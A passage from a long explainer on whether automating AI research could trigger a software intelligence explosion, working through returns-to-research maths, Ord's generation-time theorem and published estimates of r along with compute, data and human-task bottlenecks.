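With r at 0.7, efficiency grows without limit. The amount added per year also keeps rising, because it is proportional to A^0.7. Measured this way, the loop satisfies claim (b), that successive gains stop shrinking. However, the number of doublings per year falls from the start.

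With r at 1.43, each doubling takes 0.812 times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take only 1 ÷ (1 − 0.812), or about 5.3, times as long as the first, and efficiency would reach infinity after 64 months. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. The formula must stop describing the real process by then, though it may describe much of the earlier growth quite well.

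How far r is from 1 matters too. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.67, r is about 1.04 and each doubling takes 98 per cent as long as the last. At that rate, the doubling time halves only after 33 doublings, when efficiency has grown about ten-billionfold, and progress might well reach some practical ceiling first. Growth with an r of 0.96 would look almost the same for years. This makes forecasting difficult, because Cunningham and colleagues use a rough value of 1 for r.

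Forethought gives the human population as a historical example of r above 1. People thought of better ways to farm, better farming fed more people, and some of those people thought of further improvements. The population was about 200 million in the year 0 and took roughly 1,100 years to double. The next four doublings took roughly 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s because people had fewer children, even though farming kept improving, so the loop weakened at the step from more food to more people.

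### A large speed-up without acceleration

The value of r determines whether research speeds up or slows down after automation, but not how fast it is at the moment of automation. The simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses one parameter for the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research and another for the return, r.

Suppose a company's algorithmic efficiency has been doubling every 12 months. Automation then gives it about 27 times as much research labour, which makes progress ten times as fast if λ is 0.7. Compute stays fixed, and β is 1, so r is 0.7. The first doubling now takes 1.2 months, the second 1.5 and the third 1.8, with each taking longer because new ideas get harder to find. The company still completes five doublings in under ten months, which would previously have taken five years. The twelfth doubling takes almost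 12 months, about as long as doublings took before automation, but by the time it starts, efficiency has risen about 2,000-fold in less than four years. While this lasted, people outside the company would find it hard to distinguish from an intelligence explosion.

Progress speeds up further if compute keeps growing. Suppose r is 0.7 and the company doubles its chips, which doubles the number of automated researchers.

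1. The extra labour eventually yields 0.7 doublings of efficiency.
2. Those let the same chips run more researchers, who yield another 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 doublings.
3. The next round yields 0.34, and so on.

The rounds add up to 2.33 doublings, which is 3.3 times the 0.7 doublings the chips would have produced without the loop. In general, the loop multiplies progress by 1 ÷ (1 − r), which is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. When r is 1, each round is as large as the one before, so the total grows without limit.

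Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, built a tool around this formula. In *Speed-up calculator*, he credits Ryan Greenblatt with the point that automation will speed up AI progress even if no explosion follows. His version of r counts only the return that comes through thinking labour. He also accounts for growing compute, which increases the number and quality of automated researchers faster than companies now add human ones. With his quick best guesses for the inputs, software progress becomes 3.3 times as fast (the match with the figure above is a coincidence). He assumes that software accounts for half of AI progress and that compute, which keeps growing at its old pace, accounts for the other half, so overall progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast.

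This is a substantial change, but it depends on a steady supply of new chips. If compute stopped growing, progress would slow down again, so the speed-up is not self-sustaining. It could still be dangerous. Ord observes that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the growth curve, would produce a decade of human-only progress each year.

An r above 1 doesn't guarantee rapid progress either. If the first doubling in the accelerating case took ten years instead of one, the whole series of efficiency doublings would take half a century.

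### Multiplying along each loop and adding the loops

In the model so far, efficiency feeds back into research in a single step, by letting the chips run more researchers. Real feedback passes through more steps, and the exponents may change. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition from elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input.

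Suppose a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency makes models 0.5 per cent more capable, and a 1 per cent rise in capability makes algorithmic progress 0.8 per cent faster. Through this loop, which the economists call the core feedback loop, a 1 per cent rise in efficiency speeds up progress by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 per cent. Efficiency also affects progress directly, because earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder to find. If this direct effect speeds up progress by another 0.3 per cent, the total is 0.7 per cent.

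If efficiency rises by 1 per cent but yearly progress rises by only 0.7 per cent, the growth rate, which is progress divided by efficiency, falls by about 0.3 per cent. With compute, staff and other outside inputs held fixed, the growth rate rises only if the total feedback is greater than 1. This total is the product of the elasticities along each loop, added up across all the loops.

Jones's law is a special case. Its direct elasticity is 1 − β, and the loop through automated labour adds λ, so the total is 1 + λ − β, the exponent that Ord calls r.

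Because the links within a loop multiply, one weak link weakens the whole loop. If more capable models didn't speed up research, for instance because every experiment had to wait for chips, the core loop would contribute nothing, however quickly capability rose with efficiency. The condition doesn't require full automation, so the total could exceed 1 while people still did much of the work.

Elasticities can also change as self-improvement continues, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce temporary "growth spurts". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the first. Initially, a 1 per cent improvement in that process raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent. Once the first process uses only 25 units, it makes up a third of the total, and another 1 per cent improvement raises overall efficiency by only 0.33 per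 cent. At 12.5 units, the gain is 0.2 per cent. Even if the first process needed no compute, the second would still use 50 units, so overall efficiency can at most double. The loop may therefore exceed the threshold at the start and drop below it soon afterwards, unless AI begins to improve the second process too.

The capabilities useful for improving algorithms may not be the ones that matter in the wider economy. Writing faster training code is easy to check automatically, but much other work is not. If a system improves only at tasks that are easy to check, algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while broad capabilities do not. The condition for broad capabilities to accelerate therefore includes one more term, for how their response to efficiency changes as efficiency rises. Suppose the loops add up to 1.2, but the response of broad capabilities weakens by 0.3 per cent for each 1 per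 cent rise in efficiency. The total for broad capabilities is then 0.9, so their growth slows down while efficiency accelerates.

When compute can grow, economic loops add to the feedback, because better models earn revenue that pays for chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that these loops can make up for a weak core loop. In their rearranged condition for acceleration, the core loop's term corresponds to r when AI systems do all the research under Jones's law. With r at 0.6, progress would still accelerate if the economic loops contributed more than 0.4, bringing the total above 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly because those loops depend on investment and construction.

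### Infinite growth requires ever shorter generations

All the formulas above treat feedback as continuous, as if every small gain in efficiency immediately added more researchers. But a person or system must first develop the improvement, train a model with it and put that model to use. Ord reworked the mathematics to include this delay, called the generation time, and found that growth to infinity becomes much harder to achieve.

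Suppose each generation takes six months and adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million, all in two and a half years. If the same rule operated continuously, capability would reach infinity by the end of the first generation. In steps, it always stays finite, because any period contains a limited number of generations, such as 20 in ten years, and each adds a finite amount. This holds whatever rule sets the size of the steps, and even if generations get shorter, as long as they can't become shorter than some minimum, even a minute.

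However, the steps don't have to grow at all if generation times shrink quickly enough. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into one year. Even if each adds only one point of capability, the total passes every finite number before the year is over. Yudkowsky's imagined chip designers, who complete each doubling in half the time of the last, reach infinity for the same reason.

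Ord's theorem states exactly when this happens. Capability goes to infinity in finite time if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times, added together without end, come to a finite total. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
- The gains, added together without end, exceed every finite level.

If each generation takes 10 per cent less time than the last, the Zeno condition is satisfied, because all the generations together take ten times as long as the first. The condition isn't satisfied if the second generation takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long, and so on. With a first generation of 12 months, the next three would take six, four and three months, and the first thousand would take about seven and a half years in total. But that total grows without limit as more generations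 are added, so there is no date by which infinitely many have finished.

If generation times shrink too slowly, capability stays finite at every date, however large the gains. This is the case when generations take 12, six, four and three months, and so on. If the times shrink only slightly faster, with the original time divided by the generation number to the power 1.01, the Zeno condition holds. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are then enough to make capability infinite, because their sum has no upper limit. Gains that are each four-fifths of the previous one are not enough, because their sum levels off.

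Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Among the loops he describes, replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, improving a model's main training run takes months, and revising a harness takes seconds. He doesn't expect the harness loop to take off by itself.

Growth can still be super-exponential under this limit on infinite growth, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising. Larger steps alone can produce this. Ord gives the example of a capability that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after. If the pattern lasted a year, capability would multiply by about 310 but remain finite at every date. The threshold of r = 1 also still applies when growth happens in discrete steps. With λ at 1, β at 0.7, a fixed generation time and 50 per cent growth in the first generation, capability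 grows by 56, 65 and 75 per cent in the next three generations.

This distinction doesn't appear in the usual economic models, because they make progress proportional to A raised to a power, and every faster-than-exponential curve of that kind reaches infinity in finite time. If progress is instead proportional to A multiplied by its logarithm, growth is super-exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. Ord considers this formula plausible if A is the number of automated researchers and each contributes slightly more in a larger community, in proportion to the logarithm of its size. Such formulas are rare exceptions in continuous time, but when feedback comes in steps, super-exponential growth without an infinity is normal.

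A falling doubling time is evidence that capability is accelerating, but not that it is approaching infinity. If a new model takes 12 months to develop and is four times as capable as the last, capability has doubled every six months. If its successor also takes 12 months but is 16 times as capable as it, the doubling time falls to three months, even though the generations are no shorter. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

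Some measures of capability could also reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable at a certain type of task, this average becomes infinite, even though the share of correct answers might rise only from 99.9 to 100 per cent. He considers METR's time horizon somewhat similar. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the types of task in the test, but it could still be poor at learning from few examples or at creative work.

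### How delay slows the amplification

Delay limits the speed of a feedback loop even when infinity is not in question. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* analyses this with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the number of people each patient infects. It combines three quantities:

- the potential gain in research productivity from a small improvement in capability;
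- the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment and so reaches the next system;
- the loss of productivity because further progress has become harder.

Suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 6 per cent, but only half of that gain is realised, and rising difficulty lowers productivity by 2 per cent. The reproduction number is then 0.5 × 6 ÷ 2 = 1.5. If one of two otherwise identical research programmes made a small extra improvement, its lead would widen over time, whereas it would shrink if the reproduction number were below 1. Jones's law also fits this model when capability is the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency and AI systems do all the research. The gain is then λ and the rising difficulty is β, so if the full gain is realised, the reproduction number is λ/β, which is also the return to research.

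The threshold of 1 applies whatever the delay, but the delay limits how fast a lead can grow. However much research a company does, its lead multiplies by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle. If that number is 1.5, the lead can grow at most 2.25-fold a year with a six-month cycle, about fivefold with a three-month cycle, and 1.5-fold with a one-year cycle. Beyond a certain point, a company can therefore widen its lead faster by shortening the cycle than by adding research effort.

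Just above the threshold, amplification may be almost undetectable. For example, a lead grows by only 6 or 7 per cent a year if the reproduction number is 1.1, a cycle takes six months, and research moves fast enough that rising difficulty alone would erode the lead at a rate of 100 per cent a year. With a reproduction number of 0.9, the lead would shrink at a similar pace, and ordinary fluctuations in progress could easily hide the difference. A company far below the threshold might advance much faster simply because it was spending more, so the speed of progress is a poor guide to whether the feedback amplifies itself.

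The paper also simulates systems that approach a fixed ceiling. The inputs are illustrative assumptions, so only the comparisons are informative. Without feedback, a system reaches 80 per cent of the ceiling after 96 years. Weak feedback, which keeps the reproduction number below 1, shortens this to 74 years. Feedback six times as strong shortens it to about 25 years by raising the number modestly above 1 until the approaching ceiling makes progress too hard. The system keeps the capability it gained during this period, even after the amplification ends.

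The loop may extend beyond one organisation. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.5 units at the other, through publications, shared software and staff who change jobs. Each unit then leads to 1.2 further units in total, enough to sustain amplification that neither laboratory could sustain alone. A laboratory that measured only its own loop would find a reproduction number of 0.7 and wrongly conclude that its improvements were dying out.

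## Estimates of the returns to AI research, and what could lower them

No one has yet observed fully automated AI research, so every estimate of the return to research, r, comes from research that people did. The usual method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if a field's algorithms double in efficiency once a year while its research effort doubles every nine months (1.33 doublings a year), r is 1 ÷ 1.33, or 0.75.

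### Estimates from past research

The best-known study of other industries is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles I. Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. It found that steady progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development took more and more research labour, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) recount in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. This shows that ideas get harder to find, but it does not imply that r is below 1. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.4, r is 2, and a field still has to double its research effort for every fourfold gain in efficiency to keep progress steady.

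Bloom and his co-authors also measured research effort by spending, which covers equipment as well as people. A software feedback loop on a fixed stock of chips adds only labour, and the return to labour alone is lower than the return to all inputs together.

For software, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated in 2024 that r was 0.83 for computer chess. Later estimates for AI are mostly higher. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) compares how fast efficiency doubled with how fast research inputs grew, and estimates r at 1 to 4. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) fits r to the history of several AI fields, measuring labour by the number of people who had published papers in each field. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli,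 2026) lists these figures beside Tadepalli's own.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | About 1 | None given |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden for Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
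| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson for Forethought | AI software | None given | 1–4 |

Most of these ranges include values above and below 1, so we can't tell from them whether research would speed up or slow down after automation. Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies entirely above 1, but only just, and they warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

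The estimated return depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency is assumed to grow. Cunningham and colleagues get their value of 1 by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort each triple every year. If efficiency instead grew tenfold a year, which is Ho's 2026 estimate for the whole process of making a model, the same calculation would give 2.1. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, which is an estimate for the first stage of training at the largest scale, the result would be 0.83.

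### Why machines may get different returns from people

When a field of research expands, it may have to hire less able people, but copies of an AI system don't get worse as their number grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes this point about technology in general. It starts from a conservative estimate that 100 times as much research effort in a year is worth about a 30-fold speed-up, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.74. If part of the gap between 100 and 30 comes from falling ability, λ would be closer to 1 for AI. With β at 1, moving λ from 0.74 to 1 would raise r from 0.74 to the threshold of 1.

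Rising compute, by contrast, may have made the estimates too high. Researchers had far more chips every year in the period that the estimates cover, and some of what looks like software progress may have needed those chips. Davidson suggests that researchers may have been picking easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware, which they couldn't do if the hardware stopped growing. He therefore lowers his own estimate from about 3, a figure that already allowed for the compute that experiments need.

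Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates mostly use training efficiency, although the number of automated researchers a company can run depends directly on inference efficiency, the amount of work a finished model does with a given amount of compute. No one knows whether the two have similar returns. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools and harnesses, and counting those would raise r.

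Economists have checked Jones's law only against growth of a few per cent a year, and growth in an intelligence explosion would be many times faster. Some problems have to be solved one step at a time, so a very large increase in labour may help less than the law predicts.

### The case that an explosion is possible

Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI, Christoph Winter of the University of Cambridge and 20 co-authors published the fullest recent case for an explosion in September 2026. By an explosion they mean years of progress compressed into months or less, and they claim only that the evidence makes one possible. The co-authors include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, the economist Anton Korinek, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, as well as Davidson and Eth.

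Chan and colleagues begin by estimating how many automated researchers existing chips could run. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens to do what would take a person up to a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that a system with an expert's skill would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems.

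They then ask whether this workforce would more than offset the rising difficulty of research. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results for three AI fields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

A λ of 1.40 is strange, however, because it means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress. Duplicated effort should keep λ at or below 1, as both Tadepalli and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* assume. If λ is 0.7 and r stays the same, β is about 0.5 and each doubling takes 87 per cent as long as the last. The tenfold speed-up then needs 17 doublings instead of between eight and nine, and arrives after about 32 months, provided that efficiency can still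 rise more than 100,000-fold before it reaches a ceiling. It could come sooner, because the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump in speed at the moment of automation.

All these figures describe research that AI does alone. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the present feedback is to the threshold. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If r is 1, those points must also double research effort to keep progress at the same rate, which means roughly 15 per cent more effort per point. Staff at Anthropic reported a fourfold uplift after models had gained 16 points, or about 9 per cent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that is very likely an overestimate.

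Chan and colleagues accept that the feedback has not reached the threshold but expect newer systems to be approaching it. The size of the gap is uncertain because the threshold depends on r. If r is 2.1, as follows from efficiency growing tenfold a year, the threshold falls to between 7 and 8 per cent per point, and a fourfold uplift would already exceed it.

### Capability and efficiency both have to improve

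The models behind these estimates treat researchers as interchangeable, so enough weaker researchers can replace a stronger one. On that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli, also at GovAI, finds this implausible. The same assumption implies that enough copies of a weak model would equal a strong one.

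His alternative divides AI research into many tasks, all of which are necessary. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research a unit of inference compute produces on those tasks, so getting better at a task AI can already do counts as a gain in efficiency. The amount of inference compute is fixed.

Self-sustaining acceleration requires returns above 1 for both efficiency and capability, and the smaller return eventually determines the pace. If only efficiency improves, automated work comes to need almost no compute, but the tasks that humans still have to do limit progress. Greater capability lets AI take over those tasks, but without efficiency gains the same chips have to cover more work. For example, chips that can run 1,000 automated researchers still run only 1,000 after AI has learned to do the last human task.

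The efficiency return is the ordinary r, applied mainly to the cost of running models. Tadepalli combines the four measurements below, giving half the weight to the first and a sixth to each of the others. The last column shows what the return would be if he had used only the measurement in that row, with staff at leading companies growing about 2.4-fold a year.

| What became more efficient | Growth per year | Return if used alone |
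|---|---|---|
| Running open models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Training language models to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Training image classifiers to a fixed performance | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training language models, counting only gains that work at any scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

The weighted average is about 2.5-fold a year, which gives a return of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

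Capability is harder to measure because no complete list of AI research tasks exists. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead, in four steps.

1. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or about 2.8 times a year.
2. He attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software and the rest to more compute, which leaves about 1.3 doublings a year.
3. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still have to do.
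4. As the human share shrinks, the most research that unlimited AI labour could produce rises steeply.

Together these steps give a capability return of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Doubling total research effort cuts the human share of tasks by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the limit on research output about 11-fold.

The third step uses only 15 tasks, the ones in METR's collection that took people more than four hours. Including every task longer than one hour would lower the return to about 1.4. The method also assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer.

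To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded 1, the model's condition for an explosion, in 49 per cent of the draws. Only the capability return exceeded 1 in 37 per cent, only the efficiency return did in 7 per cent, and neither did in the remaining 7 per cent. The median capability return was 2.01, compared with 3.45 under his preferred inputs, and the median of the smaller of the two returns in each draw was 0.99.

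He stresses that 49 per cent is the share of draws that produced an explosion, using ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, and not the probability of one. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, since it was the lower return in 80 per cent of the draws. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, whereas knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24 per cent. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

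Some of the measurements are poorly matched, since the figures for running costs cover April 2024 to November 2025 while those for staff begin in late 2022. The model also excludes the possibility that AI takes over all the tasks, and it doesn't account for the extra benefit of a system that chooses research directions better than any person. Its largest omission is probably the compute that experiments use.

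### Chips for experiments

How much a shortage of chips for experiments would hold back automated researchers depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, extra thinking can keep making up for the shortage. If it is below 1, research effort approaches a limit set by the available compute.

In an example from Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is about 0.83, and an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weight on the two inputs, research effort could at most double under the same formula.

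Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and they used two methods to examine how the companies' mix of chips and staff responded.

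- **Counting total research compute.** The elasticity is 2.58, so thinking and compute replace each other easily. An explosion is possible if λ exceeds β, the usual condition that r is above 1.
- **Counting experiments close to the size of the largest models.** The elasticity is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Extra thinking is then useless without extra experiments, and an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve.

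The results differ because models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even though a unit of compute became cheaper. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If the price is measured per unit of compute, they were buying more of an input that had become cheaper, whereas if it is measured per near-frontier experiment, they were paying more for an input they could not do without. Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find, because an explosion could then happen even with a constant number of human researchers.

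Their data can't show which of the two is right. They lacked figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. For the same company and year, the 90 per cent estimate for experiments that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies that research compute was nine times training compute. The assumption weakens the second result most, because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

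The best reply to the objection that compute limits AI research is that better researchers need fewer large experiments. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. If a test using a thousandth of the compute is as informative as a full-scale one, they can run a thousand tests with the compute for one full-scale experiment. But extrapolation has to keep improving, because a one-off gain raises the limit without removing it.

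Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms let experiments use less compute. On the near-frontier view this helps less, because the same algorithms also make the largest models more powerful, so realistic tests need more powerful models too. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on compute mixed. They accept that a software explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

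Time, like chips, can be scarce. The longest training runs take three months or more, and adding researchers can't speed up a run once it has started. But companies can repeatedly improve a finished model without training a new one, and Forethought argues that more efficient algorithms would shorten training. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much either method can achieve.

### Gains that work only at a larger scale

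The 0.10 in the table of efficiency measurements comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. They retrained older types of language model with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the differences to the largest training runs. According to Tadepalli, Gundlach's team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, while changes that help equally at any scale contributed a factor of only 2.6. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is one of the scale-dependent changes, improving efficiency greatly in large training runs but only slightly in small ones.

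If this pattern continues, a fixed supply of compute could stop recursive self-improvement even if researchers keep making discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or compute, whichever is smaller. Suppose compute is 100. Raising efficiency from 50 to 100 raises capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company buys more chips.

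They also give the best reply, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. They had little reason to look for methods that get more out of a fixed amount, and they couldn't have tested algorithms meant for chips that nobody had. An AI system working with fixed compute would have a different incentive, and academic laboratories with small budgets already do some of this research. The reply is plausible, but if it is right, the historical r describes a different search from the one that would follow automation. Nobody has measured the return to looking for algorithms with fixed compute.

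### Data

Language models have learned mostly from internet text and from examples that experts wrote. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. Some of that progress can happen only once, because a company that has filtered the bad text out of its training set can't gain as much by filtering again.

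Much recent progress has avoided this shortage. In mathematics and programming, models produce their own attempts at a problem and learn from the ones that pass an automatic check. The method suits AI research fairly well, because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improved. It is less suited to biology, where checking an attempt may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

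A 2024 study by Ho and others suggests that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. If so, better algorithms would relieve a shortage of data. Such a shortage therefore seems less likely to stop AI research from improving than to keep its improvements from reaching other fields.

### Tasks that only people can do

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin F. Jones, 2025) identifies three things that determine how much AI can speed up a field: the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. The third can matter more than the second. Suppose people still have to do half the tasks, and each task needs a fixed amount of work. Even infinitely fast AI can then only double research output, because people can put at most twice as much effort into their half. If people have to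 do only a tenth of the tasks, output can increase at most tenfold.

These limits are so low because they rest on the assumption that no task can substitute for another. Tadepalli uses an intermediate degree of substitution, so extra work on automated tasks partly makes up for too little work on the human ones. The limit is then about sixfold when people do half of the tasks and about 370-fold when they do a tenth. He notes that nobody has estimated the degree of substitution for AI research, so he takes it from models of the whole economy.

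Acceleration depends on whether the human share keeps shrinking fast enough. In Tadepalli's model, the share never reaches zero, but an explosion can still happen. Davidson, Korinek and two colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026 with a model that includes hardware as well as software. In these models, a single remaining human task does not necessarily stop the process. This conclusion doesn't apply if the last tasks, such as judging which research questions are worth asking, can't be automated at all. If the human share stayed at a tenth, research could speed up greatly, but the speed-up would not be self-sustaining.

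### Ceilings, spurts and narrow progress

The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect are most likely where checking a result takes little time and computing power. An agent can tell within minutes whether a change makes a model run faster, but finding out whether a new architecture is better may require an expensive training run. Companies have already made some of the easy gains that are available only once, such as removing duplicated text from training data or correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data.

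However, progress can continue after individual methods reach their limits. Between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by a factor of about 700. Many of the individual improvements must have had limits, but as one method was exhausted, people found another. Automated research could continue this way only if AI can also find the next method, including methods that take a lot of resources to check. Chan and colleagues grant that r must eventually fall below 1 and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before it does.

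A related worry is that AI research could accelerate without most other AI abilities improving faster. The best evidence against this is that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by a nearly constant amount for each doubling of training compute, over many orders of magnitude. If efficiency works the same way as compute, each further doubling of efficiency should keep raising capability by about the same amount.

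This evidence has two weak points. Efficiency gains may not have the same effect as more compute, because so many past gains depended on scale. The benchmarks in the index also tend to test tasks that are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. They add that a narrow system might discover something generally useful, such as an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples.

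### Apples within reach

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks all the apples up to a certain height but can't reach any higher, so a second robot of the same kind adds almost nothing. People are slower, but they can climb to reach the remaining apples.

The comparison implies that an agent's test results depend heavily on what earlier agents have already done. An agent can improve an algorithm a good deal if only people have worked on it before, but far less if other agents have. The forum version, *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, estimates from a loose reading of the evidence from March 2026 that agents could advance an optimisation problem by about as much as a professional would in a month before they needed a stronger model or a better harness.

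METR later tested this on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as they can. Cunningham and colleagues report that an agent found improvements cheaply at first, but its gains roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, and the return to spending on them fell much more slowly. The agent's results come from one run on one problem, so the point at which they levelled off may not be typical.

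The apple-picking model's limit applies to a single generation of AI, but recursive self-improvement replaces each generation with a new one. A more capable AI would find improvements that its predecessor couldn't, so each release would produce a one-time jump in progress. Whether the jumps shrink depends on how much more capable each AI is and how many improvements that puts within reach. The experiment used a fixed AI model, so it measures neither, but it does undermine the idea that a company could get explosive progress just by running millions of copies of the same system. Tadepalli objects instead that the apple-picking model treats AI labour as abundant and so leaves out efficiency, which he considers the more likely obstacle.

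### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert accepts that models will become central to building other models. In his Interconnects essay, he calls the process "lossy self-improvement" because he expects some of the benefit to be lost in each round of improvement. He borrows the idea of a complexity brake from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that progress in understanding intelligence makes further progress harder. Lambert sees three main sources of loss.

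Lambert thinks the research that agents can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a single measure of error, but a leading model has to be good at many things at once. He estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially in getting it without making the model worse at other things. When he was a doctoral student, between 2017 and 2022, many people expected automated methods for choosing model designs to transform the field, but those methods never changed how he worked.

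Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running agents in parallel. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and people have to direct them. A researcher may gain a lot from three or four agents, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for agents every day. The remaining loss comes from company politics, where managers decide which projects get expensive compute. Lambert thinks this will always slow progress slightly.

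These are good reasons to expect less from today's agents than we would from their number alone. But the standard model already accounts for the loss from parallel work by setting λ below 1. Even with λ at 0.4, r exceeds 1 if β is below 0.4. Directing hundreds of agents would also become easier if AI systems learned to choose the tasks themselves. Lambert doubts that they will soon do this well enough to produce a new paradigm, and he expects the intuition of the best few researchers to remain the final limit. His claim is about tasks that only humans can do, and there is little evidence on how long those tasks will stay that way.

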